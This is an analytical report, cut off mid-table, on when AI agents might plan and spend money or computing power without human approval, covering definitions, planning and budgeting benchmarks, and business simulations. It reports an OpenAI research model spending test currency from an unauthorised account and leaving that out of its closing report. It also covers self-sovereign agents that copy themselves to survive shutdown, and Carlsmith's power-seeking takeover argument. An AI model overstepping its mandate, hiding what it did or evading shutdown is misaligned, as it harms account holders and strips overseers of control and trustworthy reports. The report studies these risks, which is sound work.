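# AI systems that plan and commit resources without a human command: the capabilities required and when they might arise

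## What counts as allocating resources without a command

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. The model produces the plan, and the tools let it act, for example by searching the web, running code, sending an email or paying a supplier. People already use agents to shop and to trade, which gives the agents some control over resources. A resource is anything scarce that a plan uses up or ties down, such as money, computing power, staff time, stock or credit. This report considers the prospect of an AI system deciding on its own how to use such resources and then committing them, with no human ordering or approving the plan.

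Whether AI systems have already allocated resources without a command depends a good deal on what counts as doing so, and the term "agent" is little help. *Lost in Definition*, a policy brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared companies' definitions and found that they all require an agent to have some autonomy but agree on almost nothing else. McKinsey seems to count an ordinary customer-service chatbot, while IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots. The brief is about military procurement, but one of its questions also applies here: what can the system initiate by itself, and what needs human approval?

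*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by how much the model controls what a program does. The levels run from systems where the model's output has no effect on the program's next step to systems where the model writes and runs new code. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI white paper, rates a system's "agenticness" by the complexity of the goals it can reach and of the environments it can work in, how well it adapts, and how little supervision it needs. Both scales are reasonable, but neither measures authority over resources. A simple system may be able to spend money on a company card even if one at Mitchell's highest level has no bank account.

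### Plans and commitments

Suppose an owner gives an agent $500 and tells it to run a small online shop. The agent writes an allocation plan, a decision about which resources go to which uses, in what order, and what to hold back. It assigns $240 to forty mugs, $60 to advertising, and $200 to a reserve for a second order. The owner can still discard the plan without losing anything, because no money has been spent. Paying for the mugs is a commitment, a step that ties up a resource and can't be undone without some loss. Hires, loans, and started computations are also commitments.

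Powell (2026), in *What is a decision?*, cites the decision scientist Ron Howard, who in 1966 defined a decision as "an irrevocable allocation of resources". Powell has reservations about this definition because it excludes planning. A Google Maps route that changes with the traffic would not count as a decision, nor would the solution to an optimisation problem that nobody implements. That objection seems fair for decisions in general, but the narrow definition is useful for judging an AI system, since a language model will write a spending plan for anyone who asks. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes the same exclusion. A model that completes a text beginning "The following is a statement of an excellent business plan" is not planning in his sense unless it uses the plan to select its own actions. The word "irrevocable" is too strict, however, because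 an order for mugs is still a commitment even if the owner can return them and lose only the postage.

### Four cases, one shop

The same $500 can leave the account under four quite different arrangements.

1. **The agent proposes and a human commits.** The agent drafts the order for forty mugs. The owner reads it and pays.
2. **The agent commits within a mandate.** A mandate is the goal, budget and limits that a human has given an agent, here "run the shop, sell kitchenware, spend no more than $500". The agent orders the mugs itself, and the owner learns of it from the bank statement.
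3. **The agent commits beyond its mandate.** With the $500 gone, the agent puts another $300 of stock on the owner's personal card, which nobody told it to use.
4. **The agent obtains and spends its own resources with no sponsor.** A sponsor is the person or organisation that supplies an agent's money, accounts and computing power. Here the owner has walked away, the shop's takings pay for the stock, the server and the model, and nobody else's money or account stands behind it.

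The test is whether a human ordered or approved this use of this resource, either item by item or through a mandate that covers it. In case 1 a human orders every purchase. In case 2 the owner never mentions mugs but gives an instruction at the outset that covers buying them. There is no command for the extra $300 in case 3 or for anything the shop buys in case 4. Training a model or starting an agent does not count as a command by itself, because someone trained every model and started every agent, and counting those acts would put a human command behind everything.

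Engineers are already building payment systems around cases 1 and 2. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the specification of an open standard for purchases by agents, has a mode for each. In the "Human Present" mode, the user sees the finished basket and signs for that exact purchase. In the "Human Not Present" mode, the user signs a set of constraints in advance, such as a budget and the permitted means of payment. The agent later fills a basket and signs for it with its own key, and the merchant's software checks the basket against the constraints. The specification labels the second mode "autonomous", although every payment still depends on a human signature. A specification is weak evidence of use, and *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of agents that handle money, describes AP2 as a proposal without a widely adopted implementation as of early 2026.

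Mao and colleagues have their own scale of financial autonomy, and it fits inside the same two cases. At Level 0 the agent only advises. At Level 1 it executes types of transaction that humans have approved beforehand, and humans rule on the exceptions. At Level 2 it handles a broad range of transactions under a policy that humans review from time to time. Level 3 bears the name "fully autonomous", and even there humans set the high-level goals and constraints. So a report that a fully autonomous agent manages a portfolio may be perfectly accurate and still describe case 2. (For Mitchell and colleagues the same phrase means an agent that writes and runs its own code, which is something else again.)

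Case 3 has at least one documented instance. On 26 June 2026, an internal OpenAI research model lacked the funds to pay the fees on a coding task, so it spent test currency from an account that nobody had given it, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s agent ran out of crypto while completing a task*. The currency is worthless outside its test network. The model's closing report omitted the source of the funds, and OpenAI found out three months later. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* quotes the company's interpretation that a model can act on "its own judgment about likely harm" where it lacks the account holder's permission. Humans had set the task, but nobody had commanded the model to fund it this way.

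Cases 2 and 3 can be hard to tell apart. Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans* describes how Muse, Meta's agent, accepted a $600 offer in September 2026 for a keyboard that the reviewer Matt Robb was selling, and gave the buyer Robb's pickup address. Robb had set the permission to "Always" but assumed that Muse would still ask him about offers. Meta said that nothing had breached its privacy controls and promised a clearer prompt. This is case 2 if judged by the recorded setting, but case 3 if judged by what Robb believed he had granted. The recorded setting is probably the better test, since other people can check it, but it counts overreach as delegation when a careless permission screen leads users to grant more than they intended. Mint also cites a database kept by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, with 44 incidents up to May 2026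 in which agents clearly acted against their users' intent. That count covers many kinds of overreach, so it doesn't give a rate for unauthorised spending.

Case 3 doesn't require ambition either. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake and finds, too late for a refund, that it has bought a plane ticket to Japan. The purchase is only a blunder, but it belongs in case 3, along with the test currency, because it falls outside the mandate. An instance of case 3 is therefore evidence that an agent can exceed its authority, but explaining why it did so requires separate evidence.

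Whether AI systems already allocate resources without a command depends on which case is the standard. If it is case 2, they can already do so without a command for each act, and the open question is whether they do it well. If it is case 3, they have done it at least once, on a trivial scale, and the open questions are how often they do it and how much they commit. If it is case 4, they have not done it so far. Two people whose dates for this capability are twenty years apart may agree about the technology but have different cases in mind.

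### Automatic allocation by fixed rules

For decades, programs have committed resources without a human approving each decision. A trading program buys shares when prices meet a condition, an advertising program bids for a slot while the web page loads, and a data-centre scheduler assigns processors to waiting jobs. The sums involved can be much larger than any in the shop. By the test above, all of these are case 2, because a human set the goal and the limits, and the program commits resources within them.

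What separates them from the shop agent is who drew up the options. Powell points out that the mathematical literature on decisions starts from a variable, usually *x*, and that nobody can write down *x* before working out in plain words what there is to decide. The shop as a mathematical problem would look like this:

maximise *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃) subject to *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ = 500 and every *x* ≥ 0,

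where *x*₁ is the money for stock, *x*₂ the money for advertising, *x*₃ the reserve, and *f* the profit that the owner expects from a given split. A standard solver will find the best split, very likely faster and more reliably than a language model. It will never find that the shop should pay a student to run a market stall on Saturday, because no variable stands for the student. The agent that hears "run the shop" gets no list of variables and has to come up with them. Powell describes this step as identifying "what decisions are available to be made", and tells of touring an Amazon warehouse and looking for anything that someone could change, since each such thing was the result of a decision.

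Mao and colleagues draw a similar boundary. Their "autonomous financial agent" runs on a language model, holds assets or payment credentials over time, plans and executes transactions without approval for each one, and interacts with outside systems such as exchanges and other agents. They exclude "programmatic traders", which follow fixed rules, and "co-pilot systems", which wait for a human to confirm. They note that autonomous payment already existed and identify its combination with open-ended reasoning as new.

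A system allocates resources without a command when it makes a commitment that no human ordered or approved, having worked out for itself what the options were. A trading program that exceeds its limit because of a bug does not count, because it has committed money beyond its mandate without planning anything. The line between ordinary automation and planning does blur, since modern bidding software learns its settings from data and an AI agent running a shop may only be following a rule when it reorders mugs whenever fewer than ten remain. But learning how much to bid is different from noticing that one could stop advertising and cut the price instead.

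### Carlsmith's three properties

Carlsmith, writing at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined three properties that help to sort out how much a given case demands of a system.

- **Advanced capability:** the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, or business, military and political strategy.
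- **Agentic planning:** it draws up plans to reach its objectives, relying on models of how the world works, and then carries those plans out.
- **Strategic awareness:** those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over humans and the real-world environment.

Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning is less demanding than the term suggests. It does not require goals that the system chose, that last, or that reach far into the future. A system qualifies if it comes close enough to planning that an observer can predict its behaviour by assuming that it plans. MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan its moves, meets this standard, but a thermostat doesn't. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, also plans, but it models only the Go board, so it has no strategic awareness. A system with strategic awareness could answer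 a question like "what would happen if I had access to more computing power?" about as well as a person could, and would use the answer in its plans. Carlsmith lists muddy abstractions in this area among the most likely ways for arguments like his to mislead.

None of the four cases needs advanced capability. For the shop, case 2 needs little beyond agentic planning. Case 3 can result from a mistake, as with the plane ticket, or from a plan to use the owner's card to buy more stock. Such a plan requires at least a modest understanding of what extra resources make possible. A mug shop that has no sponsor and earns ten dollars a week more than it spends would be a true instance of case 4, but it would not threaten anyone.

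The concern about catastrophe applies to systems that have all three properties and faulty objectives. Carlsmith argues that such systems could have reason to resist correction and to gather money and computing power, since these help with almost any objective. In the worst case, he argues, humanity would permanently lose control. A system that doesn't seek power can do harm only with the power it already has, which makes its failures much easier to contain.

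### Self-sovereign agents and the road to case 4

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the National University of Singapore and UC Berkeley, gives the fullest description of case 4. It defines a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that keeps itself running by acquiring and allocating resources, and that can plan, decide and act without continuing human participation. Such an agent has four properties. Operational independence means it works without real-time oversight. Resource autonomy means it can acquire, manage and spend enough to sustain itself without a fixed human sponsor. Persistence means it can move or restart on other infrastructure, so no single actor can easily shut it down. Adaptive capability means it can change its behaviour, strategies or tools when conditions change.

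Qu and colleagues arrange the approach to this in four levels, each of which removes one dependence on other people.

| Level | What the agent can do | In the shop | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks on a sponsor's accounts | The owner pays for the stock, the server and the model | The owner ends the process or revokes its credentials |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Hold funds and cover its own running costs | The takings pay every bill | The one host or account it depends on shuts it off |
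| 3. Replication-persistent | Continue as a line of copies | The shop resumes elsewhere after a shutdown | Shutdowns that outpace new copies, or changes it cannot adapt to |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Revise its own strategies, tools and code | The shop changes its trade when the old one fails | No single party, by design |

Level 2 starts at the break-even condition, where the agent's expected income at least equals the cost of running it over the same period. The agent then no longer needs a sponsor's money, but a sponsor also supplies accounts and computing power, and a Level 2 agent may still run from someone else's account. Strictly, case 4 therefore begins between Levels 2 and 3. Level 4 makes the arrangement last longer but does not make it any less subject to human command.

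The levels measure how far an agent depends on people for its upkeep. Overstepping a mandate, as in Case 3, is a separate matter. The OpenAI model that spent the test currency was a Level 1 system, and it overstepped its mandate even though it depended wholly on its sponsor. Conversely, a developer could deliberately release a Level 3 agent, so greater independence does not require overstepping.

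Even at Level 4, a human may have chosen the goal. Qu and colleagues consider only agents whose objectives a developer specified, such as long-term survival or steady revenue, and Shavit and colleagues also set aside systems that choose their own goals. Case 4 therefore looks rather like case 2 with a very loose mandate, such as Qu and colleagues' example of users who need only tell an agent to "make money". But under a mandate someone can still cut the budget or narrow the limits, whereas in case 4 the agent gets no further instructions after the developer's and nobody can withdraw the money.

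Qu and colleagues call self-sovereign agents a near-term possibility but acknowledge that no full one exists. They argue that such agents are feasible mostly by pointing to components that exist separately, such as digital wallets and rented servers. The closest systems they name are ones like Truth Terminal, a chatbot that runs a social-media account and a cryptocurrency wallet. Most of these systems depend on a single source of income, typically the sale of novelty coins, which could end with one change in a platform's rules.

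## Testing whether a system can draw up a sound allocation plan

An agent that depends on a single source of income needs a plan for the month when that income stops. An agent running a shop on its owner's $500 also needs a plan, if only to decide how much to keep in reserve. Each item in such a plan can look sensible even if the money would run out halfway through. To judge the plan, an evaluator has to check that there is enough money for each payment when it falls due, and that no other available plan would clearly have done better.

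### A firm with $100

A small firm has $100 in cash and pays running costs of $20 at the end of each month. If its cash falls below zero, it goes bankrupt. It wants as much cash as possible after three months, and it can invest in one of two projects. Project A costs $80 and pays $140 at the end of month 3. Project B costs $40 and pays $65, also at the end of month 3.

A lender also offers the firm a $25 loan. The firm has to request it at the start, receives the money at the end of month 2, and repays $30 at the end of month 3.

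| Plan | Cash after investing | End of month 1 | End of month 2 | End of month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $100 | $80 | $60 | $40 |
| Project B | $60 | $40 | $20 | $65 |
| Project A | $20 | $0 | −$20 (bankrupt) | |
| Project A with the loan | $20 | $0 | $5 | $95 |

Project A earns 75% on its cost and B earns 62.5%, so a manager who ranks projects by return would choose A and bankrupt the firm a month before the payout. Without borrowing, B is the firm's best choice. The loan costs $5 in interest and raises the final balance from $65 to $95, but the firm must request it two months before it needs the money. A manager who first notices the problem at the end of month 1, with nothing in the bank, is too late to get the loan in time.

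This is a sequential decision problem. The state at the end of month *t* consists of the firm's cash, *c*ₜ, together with everything it has already committed to pay or expects to receive. The firm picks an action *a*ₜ from the options open to it, and its cash then changes as follows:

*c*ₜ₊₁ = *c*ₜ − *k*(*a*ₜ) − 20 + *r*ₜ₊₁

Here *k*(*a*ₜ) is the cost of the action and *r*ₜ₊₁ is the income from projects and loans at the end of the month, less repayments. The aim is to maximise the expected value of *c*₃ while keeping *c*ₜ ≥ 0 in every month. Project A on its own fails because it breaks this constraint before the final month. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026), a paper on how AI agents search for answers, sets up its problem in much the same way. Its state includes the agent's remaining tool calls and tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and that providers charge for).

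Because real returns are uncertain, a reserve can be valuable even if it earns nothing. Suppose an unexpected bill for $10 arrives in month 1 with probability *p*. Project A with the loan leaves the firm with exactly $0 that month, so the bill would bankrupt it. If bankruptcy counts as a final balance of $0, A is worth 95(1 − *p*) on average and B is worth 65 − 10*p*. B is the better choice when *p* exceeds about 35%.

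Information also costs money. Suppose instead that no bill is coming but A has a 30% chance of paying nothing. With the loan, A is then worth 0.7 × $95 = $66.50 on average, barely more than B's $65. A survey that revealed in advance whether A would pay would let the firm choose the better project each time. This would raise the average to 0.7 × $95 + 0.3 × $65 = $86, so the survey is worth up to $19.50. But the firm can't spend even $1 on it up front and still run A, because A leaves no spare cash at the end of month 1. The firm can benefit from the survey only if the surveyor will wait until month 3 for payment.

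Mathematicians have studied versions of this problem for years. *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility* (2026) cites "bandits with knapsacks", a 2013 model in which a player tries to earn as much as possible from uncertain options before a limited resource runs out.

To handle the firm well, a system has to forecast costs, payoffs and dates. It has to search through combinations of options, since the loan is no use without project A and A is ruinous without the loan, and its arithmetic has to keep the plan within the constraint every month. It also has to judge when information is worth paying or waiting for, and replan when a bill arrives. Researchers have tested all of these abilities, though mostly one at a time. The firm's problem is easier than a shop agent's in one respect, because the firm's options are already listed, while a shop agent has to find out for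 itself that there is a lender.

### Search and classical planning

Search has been tested the longest. A classical planning task specifies where things are, where they should end up, and which actions are possible, with the exact effect of each. The answer is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. In Blocksworld, the best-known family of these tasks, the actions move blocks between stacks.

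For several years language models were bad at planning. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 and BLOOM Blocksworld tasks that involved at most five blocks and mostly needed no more than eight moves. All the models did poorly, compared with a preliminary human baseline of 78%. Even on tasks InstructGPT-3 had solved, its accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers changed the worked example in the prompt. GPT-4 later fell short on most of the Blocksworld tests in the same group's benchmark, *PlanBench* (2022). In the group's *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), the best ordinary model solved 62.6% of the Blocksworld tasks. OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before answering, did much better, but their accuracy fell quickly as the plans got longer.

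That picture is now out of date. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, since revised to cover newer models) tested language models on 360 newly generated tasks in eight families from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Some of the Blocksworld tasks have hundreds of blocks and need more than a thousand steps. The models worked without tools, and a separate program checked every plan. For comparison, the researchers ran dedicated planners, including competition winners, for up to 30 minutes per task. They also made a version of each task with scrambled names, replacing words like "drive" with random strings. This makes no difference to a dedicated planner, but it removes the clues that a language model gets from words.

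| System | Tasks solved (of 360) | Solved with names scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (dedicated planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (dedicated planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro may have remembered similar tasks from its training. In its reasoning, it often identified four of the eight families despite the scrambling, for example by recognising the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban from its grid. But on the four families it never identified, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total when the names changed. Memory probably helps, but it can't explain most of the result.

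It is less clear whether these scores carry over to allocating money. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved fewer tasks than LAMA in the two families closest to resource management, Rovers (16 to 34) and Transport (30 to 33). The tests also accept any valid plan, however wasteful. If the $100 firm's goal were only to survive for three months, doing nothing, taking project B, and taking A with the loan would all earn full marks, although their final balances are $40, $65 and $95. Corrêa and colleagues leave out tasks that require the best plan, involve quantities, or depend on time, and allocation tasks usually do all three. The effect of every action in their tasks is also known in advance, so holding a reserve would have no value.

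### Dividing a budget

Sharing money among several uses is closer to the shop's problem than stacking blocks is. *ZEBRA* (Hamri and Talgam-Cohen, May 2026) tested how well language models split a budget between the phases of a programming job: planning, breaking the job into parts, writing the code, and refining the result. In ZEBRA's method, the model estimates only how useful the spending on each phase would be, and an algorithm chooses the split. The more obvious method is to ask the model for the split directly.

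For each phase, the model estimates how much text the phase must produce to reach about half of its potential quality and how much to reach about 90%. It also estimates a ceiling on what the phase can contribute. These answers fix a curve for phase *i*,

*f*ᵢ(*x*) = *a*ᵢ(1 − *e*^(−*b*ᵢ*x*)),

where *x* is the money spent on the phase, *a*ᵢ is the ceiling, and *b*ᵢ sets how fast the benefit levels off. The algorithm then maximises the sum of the curves within the total budget. At the best split, one more dollar does the same amount of good in every phase that receives money:

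*a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ*e*^(−*b*ᵢ*x*ᵢ) = λ.

The algorithm adjusts λ until the amounts add up to the budget. A phase gets nothing if its first dollar would add less benefit than λ. For example, if two phases have ceilings of 0.6 and 0.9 and rates of 0.5 and 0.2 per dollar, a $10 budget splits into about $3.59 and $6.41. A $1 budget goes entirely to the first phase because its benefit rises faster at first, even though the second has the higher ceiling. A variant of ZEBRA multiplies the phases' contributions instead of adding them, because one failed phase can spoil the whole job.

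Hamri and Talgam-Cohen ran 150 programming tasks with half the money each would use without a limit. The multiplying variant kept 94.4% of the unlimited quality, while a model that chose the split directly kept 88.1%. The direct method put roughly half the money into refining whether the task was easy or hard, while ZEBRA shifted money towards refining as tasks got harder. In a more informative comparison, the researchers gave the model its own curves and let it divide the money, which lowered the score by about 4 points. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) describe the same pattern in *Teaming Up with AI*, where the models could predict what tasks would need but did not necessarily optimise well given those predictions.

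These results call for some caution. The main experiments used two old models, GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, although ZEBRA kept its lead when the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro supplied the estimates. The main results also exclude the budget used to get the estimates, which was about a third of the total at the tighter limit. On a three-phase question-answering job, an equal split did as well as ZEBRA. When the estimates were counted against the same budget, ZEBRA's lead over the direct method on that job was no longer significant at the tighter limit.

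Newer models also struggle to divide a budget by themselves. In *R^3-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models sets of six problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning, with one allowance of tokens or actions for the whole set. The allowance was either 20% or 80% of what the model used without a limit. The researchers then used the model's record on each problem alone to work out the best split in hindsight. Across 72 combinations of model, setting, subject and allowance, the hindsight split scored higher than the model's own in 71 and tied in the other.

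An equal split is a fairer comparison than one that relies on hindsight, which no model could be expected to match. With the looser allowance and no tools, the equal split beat three of the six models. This comparison still somewhat favours the equal split, because it counts a problem as solved if any recorded attempt succeeded within a sixth of the allowance. When the allowance was tight, the models most often missed problems they could solve because they had used it on other problems; when it was loose, they more often stopped after partial progress. General ability did not predict which models would do well. Models within two points of each other on a composite of over fifty benchmarks differed by up to 60.6 percentage points in the share of the hindsight score that they lost.

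### Forecasting costs

Dividing a budget requires forecasts, and agents tend to underestimate costs. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded agents working on tasks without a budget limit. They then showed the same model each record up to a certain point and asked it to either estimate a range for the remaining cost or say that the task had become impossible. They tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in four environments. In all twenty combinations of model and environment, the model underestimated the remaining cost more often than it overestimated it.

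The models were also late to predict failure. On attempts that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and warned of failure only in the last fifth. These warnings were still useful. Stopping whenever the model labelled a task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens on failed attempts and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

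One of the four environments is a simulated warehouse where the agent buys stock over 24 weeks with limits on money, time and storage space. The best model's forecast range contained the true remaining cost about half the time, while the ranges from the two worst models did so 17.3% of the time. For money, a straight-line projection of past spending was often as accurate as the models' forecasts.

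These results seem at odds with ZEBRA, which relies on a model's estimates and still works. Part of the explanation is that ZEBRA tolerates considerable error. When Hamri and Talgam-Cohen added random errors of around 50% to the curves, the score fell by only 1.4 points, presumably because a good split depends more on how the phases compare than on exact values. Errors in the same direction across the phases did more damage, and at the 50% level they eliminated ZEBRA's advantage over the direct method. Lin and colleagues found errors of this more damaging kind.

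A planning error does even more harm at the $100 firm, which goes bankrupt if its balance falls below zero. An agent that expected running costs of $10 a month would calculate that project A never takes the balance that low, skip the loan, and go bankrupt in month 2.

### Learning before committing

An agent often can't forecast well until it has tried something. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) includes three business tests built around this problem, each lasting 100 periods.

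- **Procurement:** the agent gets a budget and a price list for bundles of products, proposes a purchase plan each period, and learns how good the plan was. It never sees the formula behind the answer.
- **Scheduling:** it assigns workers to tasks without knowing which suit each other, and after each attempt it learns of one or more problems with the assignment.
- **Pricing:** it sets prices while demand shifts in a regular pattern that it has to work out from its sales.

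At the hardest level, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 54.6 out of 100 in procurement, 36.3 in scheduling and 58.7 in pricing. GPT-4o scored 9.0, 3.2 and 46.7. No model fully solved a procurement or scheduling problem above the basic level. Those models date from 2024, so the scores are out of date, but the tests can be made harder as models improve. Fish and colleagues point out that a score of 70 in procurement means purchase plans worth on average 30% less than the best one, and that a business with thin margins might need a score of 90 or 95 before it could use the agent. None of the models they tested, including some released in April 2025, scored above 70 on the hard problems.

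The procurement and scheduling tests don't penalize a bad early attempt if the agent finds a good plan later, whereas in business a bad purchase uses up cash. *AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026) tests a case where the agent can lose out by committing or by waiting. The agent meets sixty problems in a row, drawn from eight types. It may build a reusable tool for only three of the types, and each tool then earns a point whenever its type comes up again. Three types are common and five are rare, but the agent doesn't know which. Waiting to see whether a type recurs loses at most one point, while building a tool for a rare type wastes one of the three tools. The best policy is almost always to wait until a type appears a second time before building a tool for it.

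Wang and Xu ran the same sequences in four forms. In the simplest, the agent sees coloured balls and decides which colours to keep. In the second, it sees real mathematical problems but still only says whether to keep a type. In the third, it has to write code to keep a type, though nobody checks the code. In the fourth, it builds working scripts. The table shows the share of each model's commitments that were made the first time it saw a type, where lower is better.

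| Model | Coloured balls | Real problems | Unchecked code | Working scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 33% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 0% | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15% | 29% | 85% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 0% | 39% | 100% |

The decision is the same in every column. In the ball game, Opus wrote that it was still gathering information and that it was too early to commit, but in the scripting version it started writing a script for the first problem it met. This looks more like a habit than a lack of understanding, and Wang and Xu suspect that it comes from the training companies give models after their initial training. The experiment is small, with 24 sequences and one kind of investment, but it is a serious warning against judging an agent by interview. A model can explain why a shop should keep cash in reserve and still spend all of it once it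 has a purchasing tool.

### Training agents to keep within a budget

If overspending is partly a habit, training might correct it. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues at Apple and the University of Oxford trained two small models to work under budgets that changed from task to task (*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, October 2026). Most tasks came from AppWorld, a set of simulated apps in which an agent carries out requests by writing code. The budget limited the number of steps, tokens or calls to the apps, and the agent could read the total and the amount remaining at every turn.

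With 36 steps allowed, the larger model finished 37% of tasks within budget before training, and the smaller one 19%, even though the agent was told its budget. Training that rewarded only success helped, but the agent's spending then barely changed with its budget. So the researchers compared reward rules that took spending into account, measuring how far each fell short, on average, of the best rule at each budget.

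The simplest rule, which gave no reward for any attempt that overspent, fell short by 3.3 percentage points. A penalty of −1 for overspending generally kept agents within budget most reliably, but it fell short by 6.0 points, perhaps because it made them hesitate near the limit. Stopping each attempt at the limit during training did worse, at 7.6 points. Lamb and colleagues argue that this is because an agent allowed to overspend without reward also gets a signal about the actions it took after the limit. A rule that penalised both how often and how far the agent overspent did best, at 2.9 points.

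The trained agents changed how they worked as well as when they stopped. With only ten steps, they made about 1.9 app calls per step, compared with 1.5 or 1.6 when they had 32 steps. The improvement carried over to budgets they had not trained on, to unfamiliar apps, and to a separate set of personal-assistant tasks.

Wang and Xu got a less encouraging result when they trained an open model from the Qwen family on the ball game. Its rate of committing at first sight fell from 74% to 6%, and it did equally well with coins or arrows in place of balls, but it did not improve at building scripts. A plausible reason for the difference is that Lamb and colleagues' agents wrote Python code in both the training and the new tasks, while Wang and Xu's model had to move from choosing colours to writing code. If so, training a model on one kind of spending may do little to improve its performance on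 another. Lamb and colleagues trained a separate model for each kind of resource, and none of their rules produced an agent that always stayed within budget.

These experiments also don't test how an agent handles an unexpected expense like the $10 bill, because the budget varies between tasks but shrinks within a task only as the agent spends it. The evidence on replanning is thinner. Wang and colleagues measured how often six models changed strategy in a way that took account of both new evidence and the remaining budget, and only DeepSeek-V4-Pro exceeded 50%.

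### Agents that call a solver

Once somebody has written down the $100 firm's problem, a few lines of code can solve it exactly. An agent that has a solver can therefore leave both the search and the arithmetic to it, so a good plan from such an agent may not show that the agent itself can plan.

Corrêa and colleagues switched tools off, so their scores measure the models alone. That is the right choice for studying what language models can do, but the scores probably understate what an agent with tools could do, since a dedicated planner can solve some of the same tasks in seconds on a single processor. The practical concern is what the whole system, including its tools, can do with the money.

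When an agent uses a solver to produce an allocation plan, it matters whether the agent or a developer set up the problem. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, distinguishes between executing a policy and generating one. An automated trading system executes strategies that analysts defined. An agent in Foster's sense starts with a goal and works out a course of action at run time, without a complete model of the task from its designers. On this view, an agent that turns "keep the firm going" into a list of options, costs and dates, and then calls a solver, has done the planning. If a developer wrote the list and the agent only runs the solver, the developer has done most of the planning.

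ZEBRA falls somewhere between the two. Its designers chose the phases, the shape of the curves and the algorithm, and the model supplied the numbers. It is good evidence that models can estimate and that a solver makes up for their weak arithmetic, but it can't show whether a model would have thought of the phases itself. Most of the tests here have the same limit because they give the agent its options, and none of them would include a case like the student at the Saturday market stall.

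A solver can't correct its inputs either. Given the mistaken running costs of $10 a month, it would recommend project A without the loan, just as the agent did.

A better test would give the agent the firm's bank statements, its invoices and the lender's terms, and leave it to find the options. The agent could use any software, but it would have to place the orders itself, since the models in AllocBench did much worse once they had to build something. Unexpected bills would arrive at a frequency that the agent could estimate from the records. A $10 bill in month 2 bankrupts a firm that took project A with the loan, even if that was a reasonable gamble, so the evaluator would need many runs to tell bad plans from bad luck. An agent whose average result came close to the best achievable would have shown that it can plan for three months within a mandate. Keeping to a plan for longer is a separate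 ability, better tested by extended business simulations such as the one in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026).

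## Testing whether it can keep to a plan over months or years

In a simulated-business test, an agent runs a company that exists only inside a computer program. The program keeps the company's accounts and contains formulas that determine how customers, suppliers and competitors behave. The agent sees roughly what a manager would see, such as a bank balance, sales records and messages from suppliers, but never the formulas. It uses tools to set prices, order stock or apply for loans. When the agent finishes for the day, the program advances the clock, calculates what sold, deducts the bills and shows the agent the company's new position. This continues until the simulated period ends or the money runs out.

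In a simulated version of the mug shop, if the agent raised its price from $10 to $12, a formula would lower the day's orders. The agent would see only the drop in orders and would have to work out whether the price, the season or a new rival had caused it. Because the agent spends within a mandate, such simulations test case 2.

A simulated year produces far more text than a model can take in at once. The harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions, therefore has to discard old text, and the agent keeps notes on what it wants to remember. If the agent negotiates a price in March and doesn't write it down, the price is gone by June. The $100 firm's three-month problem doesn't reach the point where text has to be discarded. A simulated year can show whether an agent still follows a sensible plan after losing the text in which it made the plan.

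### The main tests

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) traces this kind of test back to Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson published in February 2025. In that test, an agent ran one vending machine over about two thousand messages, and models of the time lost coherence along the way. Vending-Bench 2, from the company Andon Labs, lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. Epoch AI, a research institute that republishes the scores, says even the top models earn only a small fraction of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could earn in the year.

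Several newer tests are more demanding. EnterpriseArena, the simulator behind *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, makes the agent finance chief of a lending company. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) has the agent run a software start-up that begins with no customers. Fan and colleagues have it run up to four online shops at once. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) has it run one online shop that buys each item from a supplier only after a customer has ordered it.

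| Test | Business | Simulated time | What counts as the result | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
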